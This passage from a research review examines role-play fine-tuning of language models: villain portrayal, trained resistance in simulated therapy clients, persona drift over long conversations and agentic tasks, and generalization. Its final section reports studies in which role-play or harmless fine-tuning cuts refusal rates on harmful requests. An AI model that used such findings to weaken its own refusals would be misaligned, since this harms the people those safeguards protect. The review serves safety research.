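The mean score falls by 0.59 from paragons to villains, about as much as one extra point of severity would lower it. Most of the drop, 0.43, is between flawed but good people and egoists. The mean falls only another 0.09 from egoists to villains, so models seem to have more trouble with selfishness than with the additional malice. The drop from flawed but good people to egoists ranged from 0.65 for Qwen3-Max to 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help them play villains, with scores of 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

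In the trait tables of *Too Good to be Bad*, the villains' traits with the largest average penalties were hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). Models often replaced manipulation with crude aggression. In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, turned this into a shouting match in which Maeve insulted Erawan and gave away the location of a key she should have bargained with, while he threatened and shoved her. The judge deducted 16 points across the two characters. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score at 2.96, kept Maeve smiling and probing for weaknesses, and lost 8 points.

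### Whether safety training is to blame

*Too Good to be Bad* attributes these results to safety training. On this account, teaching a model to be honest and considerate and to avoid causing harm also suppresses deceit and selfishness, even in plainly fictional settings. As evidence, it cites the Claude models, which ranked near the top for general chat but only 10th to 16th as villains. That comparison is weak, because DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the last two places, below every Claude model.

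The trait scores are also mixed. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones, as the explanation predicts. But loyalty had a penalty of 3.43 even in paragons, higher than the 3.33 for cruelty in villains, and there is no obvious reason safety training would suppress loyalty. Models also portrayed some openly brutal villains well, including Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, whose average penalty was only 1.29. Perhaps models struggle with any trait, good or bad, that depends on what a character wants from particular people.

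The shortage of villains is another possible cause. They make up 2.6% of the characters in the source data, and if the books and scripts that models learn from are similarly unbalanced, models have seen fewer examples of them. But scarcity can't easily explain the largest drop, because egoists are more common than paragons in the same data and still score much lower.

The LLM judge might also mark down a villain for being unpleasant or miss subtle manipulation. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* provides better evidence on both the judge and the cause. It tested five open models with 211 characters, about half of them immoral. On CoSER's test, scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower on a 100-point scale, and human raters found the same trend.

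The study then compared two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, one from before preference training with DPO and one from after it:

| CoSER score | Mostly moral characters | Mostly immoral characters |
|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity, before DPO | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Character fidelity, after DPO | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Average of all measures, before DPO | 19.7 | 15.4 |
| Average of all measures, after DPO | 25.4 | 17.8 |

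The strongest evidence for the safety explanation comes from comparing the same model before and after preference training (DPO). DPO cut the fidelity of immoral characters almost in half and slightly improved that of moral ones, and a later round of RL didn't close the gap. However, the average score for immoral characters rose, so DPO improved other parts of the performance while making these characters less faithful. The average scores for moral and immoral characters also differed by about 4.5 points before DPO. The earlier version had already gone through supervised assistant training, so the comparison can't show how well a base model would have played the same characters.

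When given an immoral profile, the models still reproduced broad personality traits such as extraversion fairly well, but their scores fell sharply on the character's immoral goals and moral outlook.

Some of the suppressed behavior can be recovered without training. The study's method, field-aware contrastive decoding, runs the model twice for each token, once with the full profile and once with a copy that leaves out the immoral parts. It then exaggerates the difference:

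z = z_full + α × (z_full − z_clean)

Here z is the score that determines how likely a token is, and α was set to 1. If the first word of a lie scores 2 with the full profile and 1 with the cleaned one, its new score is 3. This method raised character fidelity in mostly immoral scenes from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. The models evidently had some ability to play these characters that they weren't using. The result also makes it less likely that the judge simply favoured niceness, since such a judge would have given lower scores.

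### A hostile tone is easier than resistance

A character can sound hostile and still do whatever the user asks. Maeve, for example, was insulting but still gave away the key. Real resistance means the character withholds something, refuses, or holds a position when the other speaker pushes back.

Training can produce a hostile tone. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives sample replies from models made angry in different ways, and the one trained with SFT answered, "I'm absolutely furious right now." *Open Character Training* also trained a sarcastic persona. Neither example shows what the model would do if the user asked for a favour. *Speaker Verification in Agent-generated Conversations* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2024) found that older role-play models, whether prompted or fine-tuned, generally failed to match a speaker's style and sounded too similar from one character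 to the next.

Results from personality questionnaires are also inconclusive. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 models on short dialogues written to show high or low levels of five personality traits. One trait was agreeableness, the tendency to be cooperative and avoid conflict. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 for agreeableness when a prompt told it to be disagreeable, 1.2 after SFT and 1.0 after DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 1.5 with the prompt alone, 1.6 after SFT and 1.8 after DPO. Training therefore helped the smaller model describe itself as disagreeable, but the larger one could already do so with a prompt.

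A prompt can also make a character disagree with a user at first. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 275 personas to 13 small models and had users state an opinion and ask for agreement. In nine of the models, less agreeable personas agreed less often. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and 5% of the time on average across the personas. Each test was a single exchange, so users never pressed the character to reconsider. A trained model would have to keep disagreeing under that pressure to show much advantage over prompting.

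Early role-play fine-tuning did not reliably make characters firm, even in simple exchanges. *SHARP* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested how fictional protagonists responded to true and false claims from friends and enemies. Pygmalion, trained on chats between users and characters, failed to reject 76% of the false claims. Many of those failures were probably evasions, because its error rate was only 13% when neutral answers were excluded. Neeko, another role-play model, failed to reject only 12% of false claims but failed to accept 77% of true ones, so it was contrary whether or not a claim was true. Across most of the models, protagonists agreed with false claims more often when a friend made them than when an enemy did, by about 9 percentage points in English and 16 in Chinese.

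### Training a model to choose selfishly

Egoists were the hardest step in Moral RolePlay, and they have been hard to produce with other methods too. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model's internal activations to make it self-interested, but the trait's score rose by only 4.9 points. The study interprets this as resistance from the model's earlier alignment training.

Fine-tuning has had more success, at least with single decisions. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song et al., 2026) presents nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with ethical ones. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor breach that could delay an urgent shipment. The model chooses between two options and explains its choice. Among 17 prompted models, the share of choices that followed the role's values ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, and making the dilemmas harder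 had little effect.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on answers that took the role's side. For DPO, they used answers that took the ethical side as the rejected examples. After either kind of training, the models made choices that followed the role more often in all eight categories of role, from carers to business people. Asking the untrained models to reason first had a small and unstable effect. The training results are direct evidence that training can change what a character decides as well as how it talks.

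It is less clear that the new decisions are more in character. GPT-4o created each role's values to oppose the ethical ones, so a model playing a compliance officer would count as having abandoned its role if it reported the breach, even though a conscientious officer might well do so. The training and test dilemmas also followed the same design. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test decisions over several turns, so no customer or colleague could try to change the character's mind.

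### Training a client to resist

The closest evidence of trained resistance comes from simulated therapy clients. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted simulated clients who would avoid questions, become defensive or try to control the session, because existing ones open up too readily to be useful for training counsellors. They started with 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions and had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite clients' replies at points where a counsellor's remark might provoke resistance. Professional counsellors checked and corrected the labels for each type of reaction.

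The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these sessions to make ResistClient, then used RL to train it to reason in three steps: reflecting on the client's history, reading the current situation and deciding how to react. Counsellors rated each step and the reply, and an additional reward depended on whether the reply carried out the decision. That reward closes a loophole in Psy-CoT's published scoring instructions, which would let Marta plan to refuse and then give in.

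In the first test, the counsellor's lines were fixed, and the model had to resist at the same points as the client in the reference session. Precision is the share of the model's resistant replies that came at those points, recall is the share of those points at which the model resisted, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Replies that resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 36.5% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 45.1% |
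| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 63.5% | 73.9% | 68.3% | 39.4% |
| ResistClient, after SFT and RL | 70.4% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 59.3% | 62.9% | 61.0% | 35.9% |

SFT produced most of the improvement and took a small model past GPT-5.1. These figures imply that the reference clients resisted in about 34% of their replies, so the prompted Qwen resisted too often, and at the wrong moments. Training mainly improved the timing of its resistance, which matters for a believable character. The last column therefore complicates the claim that training corrected an overly compliant model.

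The second test used complete sessions with an AI counsellor. ResistClient cooperated in 60.8% of its replies, compared with 87.9% for Patient-Ψ, a prompted simulator not specifically instructed to be difficult. Another prompted simulator, set to be unreceptive, cooperated only slightly more often than ResistClient, at 62.3%. Its sessions averaged 16.7 turns, compared with 17.9 for ResistClient. The counsellors who judged the sessions found ResistClient more realistic (2.39 against 2.01 out of 3) but slightly less consistent with its profile (1.75 against 1.83). Compared with the best prompted alternative, training made the resistance more believable but only slightly greater.

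ResistClient also learned from clients who don't resist for long. Each rewritten session contained at most one main episode of resistance, and the rewriting covered only the first reply and up to three turns after it. Liu and colleagues set these limits to keep the rest of the conversation coherent. A client who eventually opens up is realistic, but a model trained the same way to play Marta might learn to refuse twice and then agree.

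### The missing test of a trained villain

The best evidence that a trained character can hold a position under pressure comes from imitating people who aren't hostile. Sturgeon and colleagues' models, trained with the full method from *Open Character Training*, defended their historical characters' false beliefs much more often than SFT models did, but the user challenged them only once. UserLM also learned to stick stubbornly to its original question by imitating ordinary users. These results suggest that training can teach firmness. It is less certain that training can make a selfish or cruel character firm, since the OLMo comparison shows that preference training weakens those characters in particular.

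There is little direct evidence on how well fine-tuned models play villains. The Moral RolePlay benchmark's ranking includes no model fine-tuned for role-play, and *Too Good to be Bad* didn't train one on the benchmark's data. The CoSER models would be natural ones to test, but they were trained on many of the same books, so a good score could partly reflect memory. The Llama model trained on CoSER's data also did very poorly on SocialBench's questions about negative social preferences, which is discouraging.

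The benchmark's public release includes more than 50,000 character portrayals for training. Only about 1,400 portrayals in the full dataset are of villains, and 200 of those are in the test set. The remaining 1,200 or so could still be enough to improve how a model plays villains, because PersonaArena achieved visible gains from 50 scenes, but they might not make those villains better at resisting a user who keeps asking.

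## Do trained characters last through long conversations and outside chat?

Developers tested most of the methods described so far only on single replies or scenes of up to about 20 turns. A character that does well in those tests could still become less distinct by the thirtieth reply, or disappear when the model switches from chat to carrying out a task. Training seems to help characters last, but mainly when the new situation resembles the training.

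### Rewarding consistency over a whole conversation

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to play a patient seeing a therapist, a student with a teacher, and a stranger making conversation. A model playing someone with depression often seems cured after a few sympathetic turns, which is a clear case of accommodation drift. Similarly, in earlier work, a teacher model could easily persuade a simulated student to switch to a learning style that was easier to teach.

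The team defined three measures of consistency. In the formulas, J is an LLM judge's verdict, which is 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they aren't. P is the persona prompt, and r_1 to r_T are the character's T lines.

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** compares each line with the persona prompt: C = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t).
- **Line-to-line consistency** compares each line after the first with everything the character said earlier: C = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t). The minimum covers all earlier lines i, so a single contradiction gives the line a 0.
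- **Q&A consistency** checks the character's answers to K questions about itself after every line: C = (1/(TK)) × ΣΣ J(a_k, â_tk). Here a_k is the answer the persona prompt implies and â_tk is the character's answer at that point.

Suppose Marta speaks ten lines and the judge finds that eight of them fit her profile. Her prompt-to-line consistency is 8/10, or 0.8. If one of her nine later lines contradicts an earlier one, her line-to-line consistency is 8/9, or about 0.89. If she answers five questions after each line and gets 45 of the 50 right, her Q&A consistency is 0.9.

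Line-to-line consistency was a poor measure of drift. In untrained Llama and Mistral models, it rose as conversations got longer, while prompt-to-line consistency fell. The team suspects that lines straying from the persona tend to agree with one another. The team therefore used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward.

Training began with SFT on conversations between small instruction-tuned models. The team then applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The model played whole conversations with a fixed partner, and the judge scored each of its lines. A second network, the critic, estimated the expected score at each point. PPO makes a line more likely if its score is above the estimate and less likely if it is below, and, like GRPO, limits the size of each change. The model's own earlier lines stay in the context, so it practices recovering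 after a lapse.

For comparison, the team trained other copies with SFT alone and with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labelled as good or bad. These are the average prompt-to-line scores:

| Role | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

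The paper reports that its method reduced inconsistency by over 55%. That figure seems to come from the chat partner, whose consistency rose by 58.5% from its starting score. The chat partner's inconsistency actually fell by 95%, from 0.381 to 0.019. The same calculation gives reductions of 97% for students and 72% for patients.

In friendly conversation, RL did almost no better than SFT alone. It helped in the two roles where the other speaker has a reason to change the character, since a therapist wants the patient to feel better and a teacher wants the student to follow the lesson. However, the SFT models had learned from machine-written conversations that included many lapses, so their poor results when playing patients are weak evidence about SFT on good character data.

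The patients' scores at different conversation lengths are the most relevant to drift:

| Lines in the conversation | Untrained | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

After PPO, consistency held steady or improved with length for the students and chat partners, as Abdulhai and colleagues describe. Contrary to their description, it fell by 0.08 for the patients, a little less than half the untrained model's decline. Each score also averages a whole conversation, so the last few lines could be less consistent than the score suggests. The therapist speaks half of the 60 lines, leaving the patient 30, far fewer than the 100 turns over which Reani and colleagues measured drift.

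A larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Without training, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.64 when playing a patient and Qwen3-32B scored 0.46, both well below the trained 8-billion-parameter model.

The results call for caution mainly because Llama 3.1 70B both assigned the rewards and scored the test, so the trained model may partly have learned what this judge accepts. The test also reused existing personas, so it doesn't show how well the training works for a new character. The judge agreed with people on prompt-to-line consistency 75–90% of the time, while people agreed with one another 71–75% of the time. That is reassuring about the judge in general, but a model trained against a judge can find weaknesses that ordinary dialogue doesn't expose. The team reports that human ratings of the trained models, based on 30 excerpts, supported the gains.

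The reward also counts every change as a fault. Real patients improve, and the team acknowledges that its method may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion. When GPT-4o-mini rated other qualities of the trained models' conversations, the simulated patients scored 40% for adaptivity, compared with 72% for the chat partners. There are no matching scores for the untrained model, so the rigidity may not come from the training.

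*TRACER* (2026) gets around this problem by training simulated users in full conversations with an assistant and rewarding them for following the course of a real person's conversation. It compares the two conversations using dynamic time warping, which can match the same development even if it comes earlier in one than in the other. A simulated customer can then change its mind if the real one did. *TRACER* needs a recorded conversation for comparison, which a developer won't have for a fictional clockmaker.

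### Speakers in public meetings

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) studied longer conversations with more speakers. They collected 1.72 million words of transcripts from a school board in Virginia, a district council in New Zealand and the appeals court in Washington, DC. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B to speak as particular board members, councillors and judges, and simulated meetings. In some versions, each remark carried a tag describing its purpose, such as proposing a motion.

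To check whether the simulated speakers stayed distinct, the researchers trained a classifier on the real people's words to recognise who was speaking. Speaker-attribution accuracy is the share of generated remarks that the classifier assigns to the intended person. Drift is the change in this accuracy between the first and last tenths of a meeting.

Fine-tuning made the speakers somewhat easier to recognise. Average accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.20 for prompted models and from 0.20 to 0.33 for fine-tuned ones. Guessing among the six to eight speakers in each group would score between 0.13 and 0.17, so the prompted speakers were barely distinct.

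Fine-tuning reduced the average size of the drift from 0.128 to 0.080 across 18 matched comparisons, with less drift in 12 of the 18. If fine-tuning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least 12 would show less drift about 12% of the time.

The whole improvement comes from four comparisons, all in the court dataset, which was the smallest, with ten hearings. There, the accuracy of prompted GPT-OSS and Qwen speakers fell by 0.30 to 0.45 over the hearing, while the accuracy of the fine-tuned versions changed by 0.03 to 0.16. The reported averages imply that drift in the other 14 comparisons rose slightly, from about 0.06 to 0.07. Llama's speakers were already fairly stable with a prompt alone.

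That small rise isn't necessarily bad, because the measure counts movement in either direction and the fine-tuned speakers often became more recognisable later in a meeting. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that later parts of a meeting look more like the training examples, which included up to 1,024 tokens of earlier discussion. At the start of a meeting, a speaker has almost no discussion to respond to.

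The same limit applied during the simulations, so a model's input never included more than the last several hundred words of discussion. This kept the persona prompt close to the text the model was writing, however long the meeting lasted. A distant prompt is one of the two suspected causes of drift, and the study can't show whether training makes up for it.

The fine-tuned characters still needed their prompts. Removing the system prompt roughly halved their attribution accuracy, while accuracy for speakers that had only been prompted fell below chance. Training had therefore stored part of each person in the weights, but not all.

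Sounding like a person also didn't ensure consistent conduct. GPT-5 checked whether speakers voted in line with the opinions they had expressed earlier in the meeting:

| Model | Prompted, with tags | Fine-tuned, with tags | Prompted, no tags | Fine-tuned, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

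With tags, every fine-tuned model did worse than its prompted version, although the fine-tuned models sounded more like their speakers. Results without tags were mixed. The figures vary considerably between institutions, and GPT-5's verdicts matched the majority of human checkers only 71% of the time. Still, the figures don't consistently show that training on someone's speech makes a model stick to that person's position.

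### E-mails written during a task

The models from *Open Character Training* were easy to recognise in chat and hard to talk out of their personas. In May 2026, a replication tested whether the personas lasted when the same models worked as agents, using software tools to complete a task. It covered 10 of the 11 personas, leaving out the misaligned one.

Each model received a long system prompt describing its tools and circumstances, followed by a user's task. It wrote structured commands to call the tools, received simulated results, and eventually sent an e-mail. The original study's classifier then predicted the persona from the body of the e-mail. An e-mail is ordinary prose, so a sarcastic or poetic personality could easily show in it.

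In chat, the replication closely matched the original results, with F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. In the e-mails, scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, depending on the model. These scores are still well above the chance level of about 0.09, so the personas were weaker but still detectable. The drop was much larger for some personas than for others.

The full training method still helped with the e-mails. Models without character training scored close to chance, and those trained only with the DPO stage scored between 0.18 and 0.26. Adding the self-written reflections and conversations therefore improved scores outside chat too, though the extra training tokens could again be the reason.

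The drop could have come from the e-mail format or from the agentic setting. In a follow-up experiment, the system prompt no longer included the tools and related instructions, and the model had to draft the e-mail instead of sending it. Most of the drop came from the agentic setting, and a smaller part from the e-mail format.

The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may have been worse at recognising personas in e-mails. But it did better on e-mails drafted without tools, which suggests that this unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop. It is less clear which feature of the agentic setting weakened the personas, because the setting combined a long prompt, several rounds of work and a strict output format.

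Losing the persona isn't always a failure. Someone who asks a sarcastic assistant to e-mail a client probably doesn't want the e-mail to be sarcastic. Keeping the persona matters more for a game character. If Marta has to look up her stock before replying to a customer, she should still sound like Marta when she answers.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from OpenAI. Using RL on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits produced gains that extended beyond the subjects used in training and lasted under adversarial pressure. RL may partly explain the difference, since the persona models learned through DPO and SFT. But the traits also differ, because training a model to be more beneficial reinforces what its developers already wanted from the assistant, whereas sarcasm conflicts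 with it.

Little evidence shows whether trained characters last when they have tasks to perform. *CustomerSim* (2026), which simulates retail customers, notes that most RL research on keeping a persona is about fictional characters in open-ended conversation.

### New users and unfamiliar characters

A role-play model also meets users and characters that were absent from its training data. Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, fine-tuned models on about 5,000 English conversations of four turns, in which the characters were real people such as historical figures. They then tested the models with three kinds of change:

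- **Users:** people with German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds, speaking those languages.
- **Characters:** fictional figures from literature, film, theatre and games.
- **Dialogue:** eight-turn conversations made by merging two shorter ones, or a small change of wording in the user's last message that called for a very different reply.

In an initial test of 11 models, three LLM judges compared the models' replies with reference replies. The more the test data differed from the training data, the more the models' scores fell.

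The team also wanted a measure that could trace the loss to its causes, and based it on mutual information. This is the amount that the input, meaning the user, the character and the conversation so far, reveals about the reply. If every character answers in the same bland way, the input reveals very little. A simple estimate is

I = (average log p of each reply given its own input) − (average log p of replies given any input)

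Suppose a model's replies have an average log-probability of −20 with the correct inputs and −50 across all possible pairings. Then I is the difference, 30. The quality score, R-EMI, is I for the model's replies minus I for the reference replies. If I is 36 for the references, the model's R-EMI is 30 − 36 = −6. If the same model's R-EMI is −12 with new users, the drop of 6 points is called R-EMID.

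The R stands for reasoning. Before the probabilities are estimated, a separate model writes a note connecting the user, character and conversation to a suitable reply. The measure was strongly related to the LLM judges' scores with these notes, but only weakly without them.

Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss:

R-EMID ≤ √(2/3) × H × (√D_user + √D_character + √D_dialogue) + 8 × Δ^(1/4)

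Each D measures how far the test users, characters or dialogues differ from those in training, and is 0 if their distributions are identical. H is the greatest combined uncertainty, over all inputs, about the correct reply and the model's reply. Δ is an upper limit on how far the model's replies as a whole differ from the references. Even small differences matter because of the square roots. A D of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the sum in brackets, and a D of 0.04 adds 0.2. The proof assumes that what counts as a suitable reply to a given input is the same in training and testing.

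By this measure, new users posed the greatest risk, especially those who spoke Chinese. The formula gives users, characters and dialogues equal weight, so the ranking reflects how far each test set had moved from the training data, and the new users changed the language of the entire conversation. The result is therefore strong evidence that a character trained in English may work badly in Chinese, but much weaker evidence of how Marta would cope with an unfamiliar customer who speaks English.

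The team then compared training methods on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B. Only RL reduced the estimated worst-case loss in most tests. Adding about 3,000 machine-written dialogues to the SFT data helped only in some cases, perhaps because nobody knows in advance which new characters users will ask for. Models trained on a larger model's reasoning performed worse than those trained with plain SFT, which fits the earlier evidence that ordinary reasoning can flatten a character.

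These findings favour RL for variety, but they give very little evidence about how long a character lasts. The longest conversations had eight turns, and most of the decline in Abdulhai and colleagues' patients took longer than that to appear.

### Staying consistent and resisting pressure

A character can match its profile in every line and still give the other speaker whatever they want. Most of the tests above can't detect this. Abdulhai and colleagues gave their judge only the profile and one line at a time, so it often couldn't detect whether the character had conceded anything.

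One of their sample conversations shows the problem. Casey is a student with social anxiety who avoids sharing opinions and constantly second-guesses decisions. Yet she answers every question the therapist asks and soon connects a troubled relationship to her parents' habit of dismissing her views. The conversation still receives a perfect 1.0 because each line sounds hesitant. *PatientAct* (2026) describes this as a common fault in simulated clients, who accept the therapist's interpretations without resistance and resolve their main problem in one session.

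The measure can detect some cases where a character abandons its persona. Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings, begins another session by dismissing "therapy-nonsense". In his fifth line, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is less capable than he pretends to be. The judge marked that line as inconsistent, which gave him a score of 0.8.

But an average barely penalizes a character who gives in late. If Marta refuses for 19 lines and promises the clock for Friday in the twentieth, she scores 0.95, although the customer has got what he wanted. *MUSE* (2026), which trains simulated Chinese users with multi-turn RL, has the same weakness because it averages a reward model's scores over all the user's messages. *PICon* (2026) questions persona agents over several turns to check their consistency, which is more demanding but different from pressing them to agree.

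A test of resistance needs a partner who wants something from the character, and a record of whether the character yields. These tests meet that standard to varying degrees:

| Test | Pressure on the character | Trained character? |
|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | One challenge to a false belief | Yes |
| Naous and colleagues | One suggestion to change the subject | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | A full counselling session | Yes |
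| *Persuasion Propagation* | Persuasion, then a delayed check | No |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Disagreement from a growing share of peers | No |

Abdulhai and colleagues come close to testing whether characters make concessions, because their therapist and teacher have reasons to change the patients and students, but the score doesn't record concessions. The public meetings, the e-mail test and the work on new users measure consistency or quality instead.

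The tests on untrained models have useful designs. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), an agent states its opinion before and after reading a persuasive argument, then again after answering eight unrelated questions. The delay helps separate a brief concession from a lasting change. For Marta, it would show whether she had only humoured a customer or had stopped being stubborn.

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) measured what share of its peers had to disagree before an agent changed its opinion. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini did so when a minority disagreed. Both models are old, but *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) still found that agents' average susceptibility to others' views in group discussions was over 80%. The share of peers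 needed to change a stubborn character's opinion would be a more informative score than the share of its lines that sound stubborn.

Prompting can produce some resistance to persuasion over several turns, but the prompt needs more than a description of the character. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) introduces a test in which a model tries to persuade a character whose psychological profile is hidden. The character's prompt contains detailed rules for how its resistance and trust should change, because the researchers argue that general role-play instructions can't reliably produce resistance that builds up. For every persuader tested, at least 15% of turns made things worse, so the prompted character evidently didn't just become steadily more agreeable.

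Among trained characters, the ResistClient model built by Liu and colleagues underwent the longest test of resistance. Their classification of resistant behaviour includes a compliant type, in which the client resists while appearing to go along with the counsellor, so a judge that counted only refusals would miss it. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) reports that simulated clients across the field still tend to comply, even those with added reasoning about resistance.

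ResistClient's training may limit how long it can keep resisting. During RL, Liu and colleagues rewarded individual replies to stored conversations, so the model never practised resisting through a complete session. Abdulhai and colleagues had their model practise in complete conversations, but they rewarded it for matching a profile. A developer could combine the two approaches by having a model play whole sessions and sharply reducing its reward whenever it concedes something its character wouldn't.

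## Does role-play fine-tuning weaken refusals of harmful requests?

Assistant training teaches a model to be polite and to refuse harmful requests. Role-play fine-tuning is meant to weaken the politeness, but it can also weaken the refusals, even when the training data contains nothing dangerous.

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much role-play fine-tuning weakens refusals. They fine-tuned 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each on a different character from RoleBench, a dataset of questions answered in characters' voices. They then gave the copies the 520 harmful instructions in the AdvBench test and used GPT-4o to check whether each reply was an explicit refusal.

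On average, the role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The share of harmful requests that the models did not clearly refuse rose from about 1 in 65 to 1 in 4. The role-play score measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so the gain mainly shows that the models learned how their characters talk.

### How the loss varies between models

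The team repeated the experiment with ten of the characters on three models, training either all the weights or only a small added set (LoRA). The table shows average refusal rates across AdvBench and two other sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 83.32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 82.96% |
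| Gemma 2 9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 85.69% |

When all weights were trained, Gemma's refusal rate fell less than a third as much as LLaMA's. With LoRA, Gemma's fell slightly more than either of the other models', so Gemma is not more robust in general. LLaMA's LoRA versions scored higher on role-play than its fully trained versions (27.62 against 26.62) and also refused more often, so better role-play does not always mean fewer refusals.

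A response can be safe without being a refusal. In one published example, a user asks what would happen if they gave someone bleach to drink. The original model explained that it could be fatal and urged immediate medical attention, but didn't explicitly refuse. The copy fine-tuned as Gaston, the vain hunter from Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, responded by boasting about his own drinking. GPT-4o's yes-or-no check could mark both as failures to refuse, so the fall in refusals doesn't measure how many more harmful requests received useful help.

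Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, also changed differently across models. When all weights were trained, LLaMA became much less resistant on average, while Qwen and Gemma became slightly more resistant. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some fine-tuned models appeared safer only because they had become worse at understanding complicated requests.

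### The character's values or the fine-tuning itself

Refusals may weaken because the model learns the character's values along with the voice. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, while the one trained as the dutiful Queen Catherine refused 94.0%. Villains generally refused less often than kind or neutral characters, although each copy also learned from different examples.

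The other possible cause is fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when the training material is harmless. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found that models became more likely to comply with harmful requests after training on mathematics, programming or classifying film reviews. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Training data that contains no refusals does not reinforce the model's habit of refusing.

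Fine-tuning on kind dialogue can also weaken refusals. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four small models on 1,431 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a set of sympathetic conversations about people's feelings. They counted how many of 300 harmful instructions each model answered without a standard refusal phrase. The share rose from 40% to 75% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 60% to 88% in Mistral 7B and from 37% to 59% in SmolLM3-3B. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused hardly anything even before fine-tuning.

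The content of the data still mattered. When Cheung and Yang used the same number of conversations in which the user was disagreeable, all four models answered fewer harmful instructions than before training. So training data can include difficult speakers without weakening refusals. But these conversations trained the models to respond to a difficult person, not to speak as one, which a model playing Marta the clockmaker has to do.

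#### A harmless role

The closest published test of the role itself used the role of a tourist guide. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with LoRA on harmless questions about Singapore and answers written by GPT-4. Thousands of the answers contained remarks such as "as an AI". The team made versions of the data with and without those remarks, and with and without an instruction telling the model that it was a tourist guide in Singapore.

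They then asked 5,000 harmful questions and had a judge model count the unsafe answers. All the fine-tuned models in this table learned from answers in the same simplified format:

| Training data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| AI remarks kept, no role | 3.1% | 24.0% | 4.3% |
| AI remarks kept, tourist guide | 4.5% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| AI remarks removed, no role | 39.3% | 38.0% | 5.8% |
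| AI remarks removed, tourist guide | 64.2% | 32.8% | 6.4% |

In Llama 3, harmless training without the AI remarks raised unsafe answers by about 35 percentage points, and the tourist-guide instruction added another 25. So even a role with no harmful values can weaken refusals. But the same role slightly reduced unsafe answers in Mistral and made almost no difference in Qwen2.

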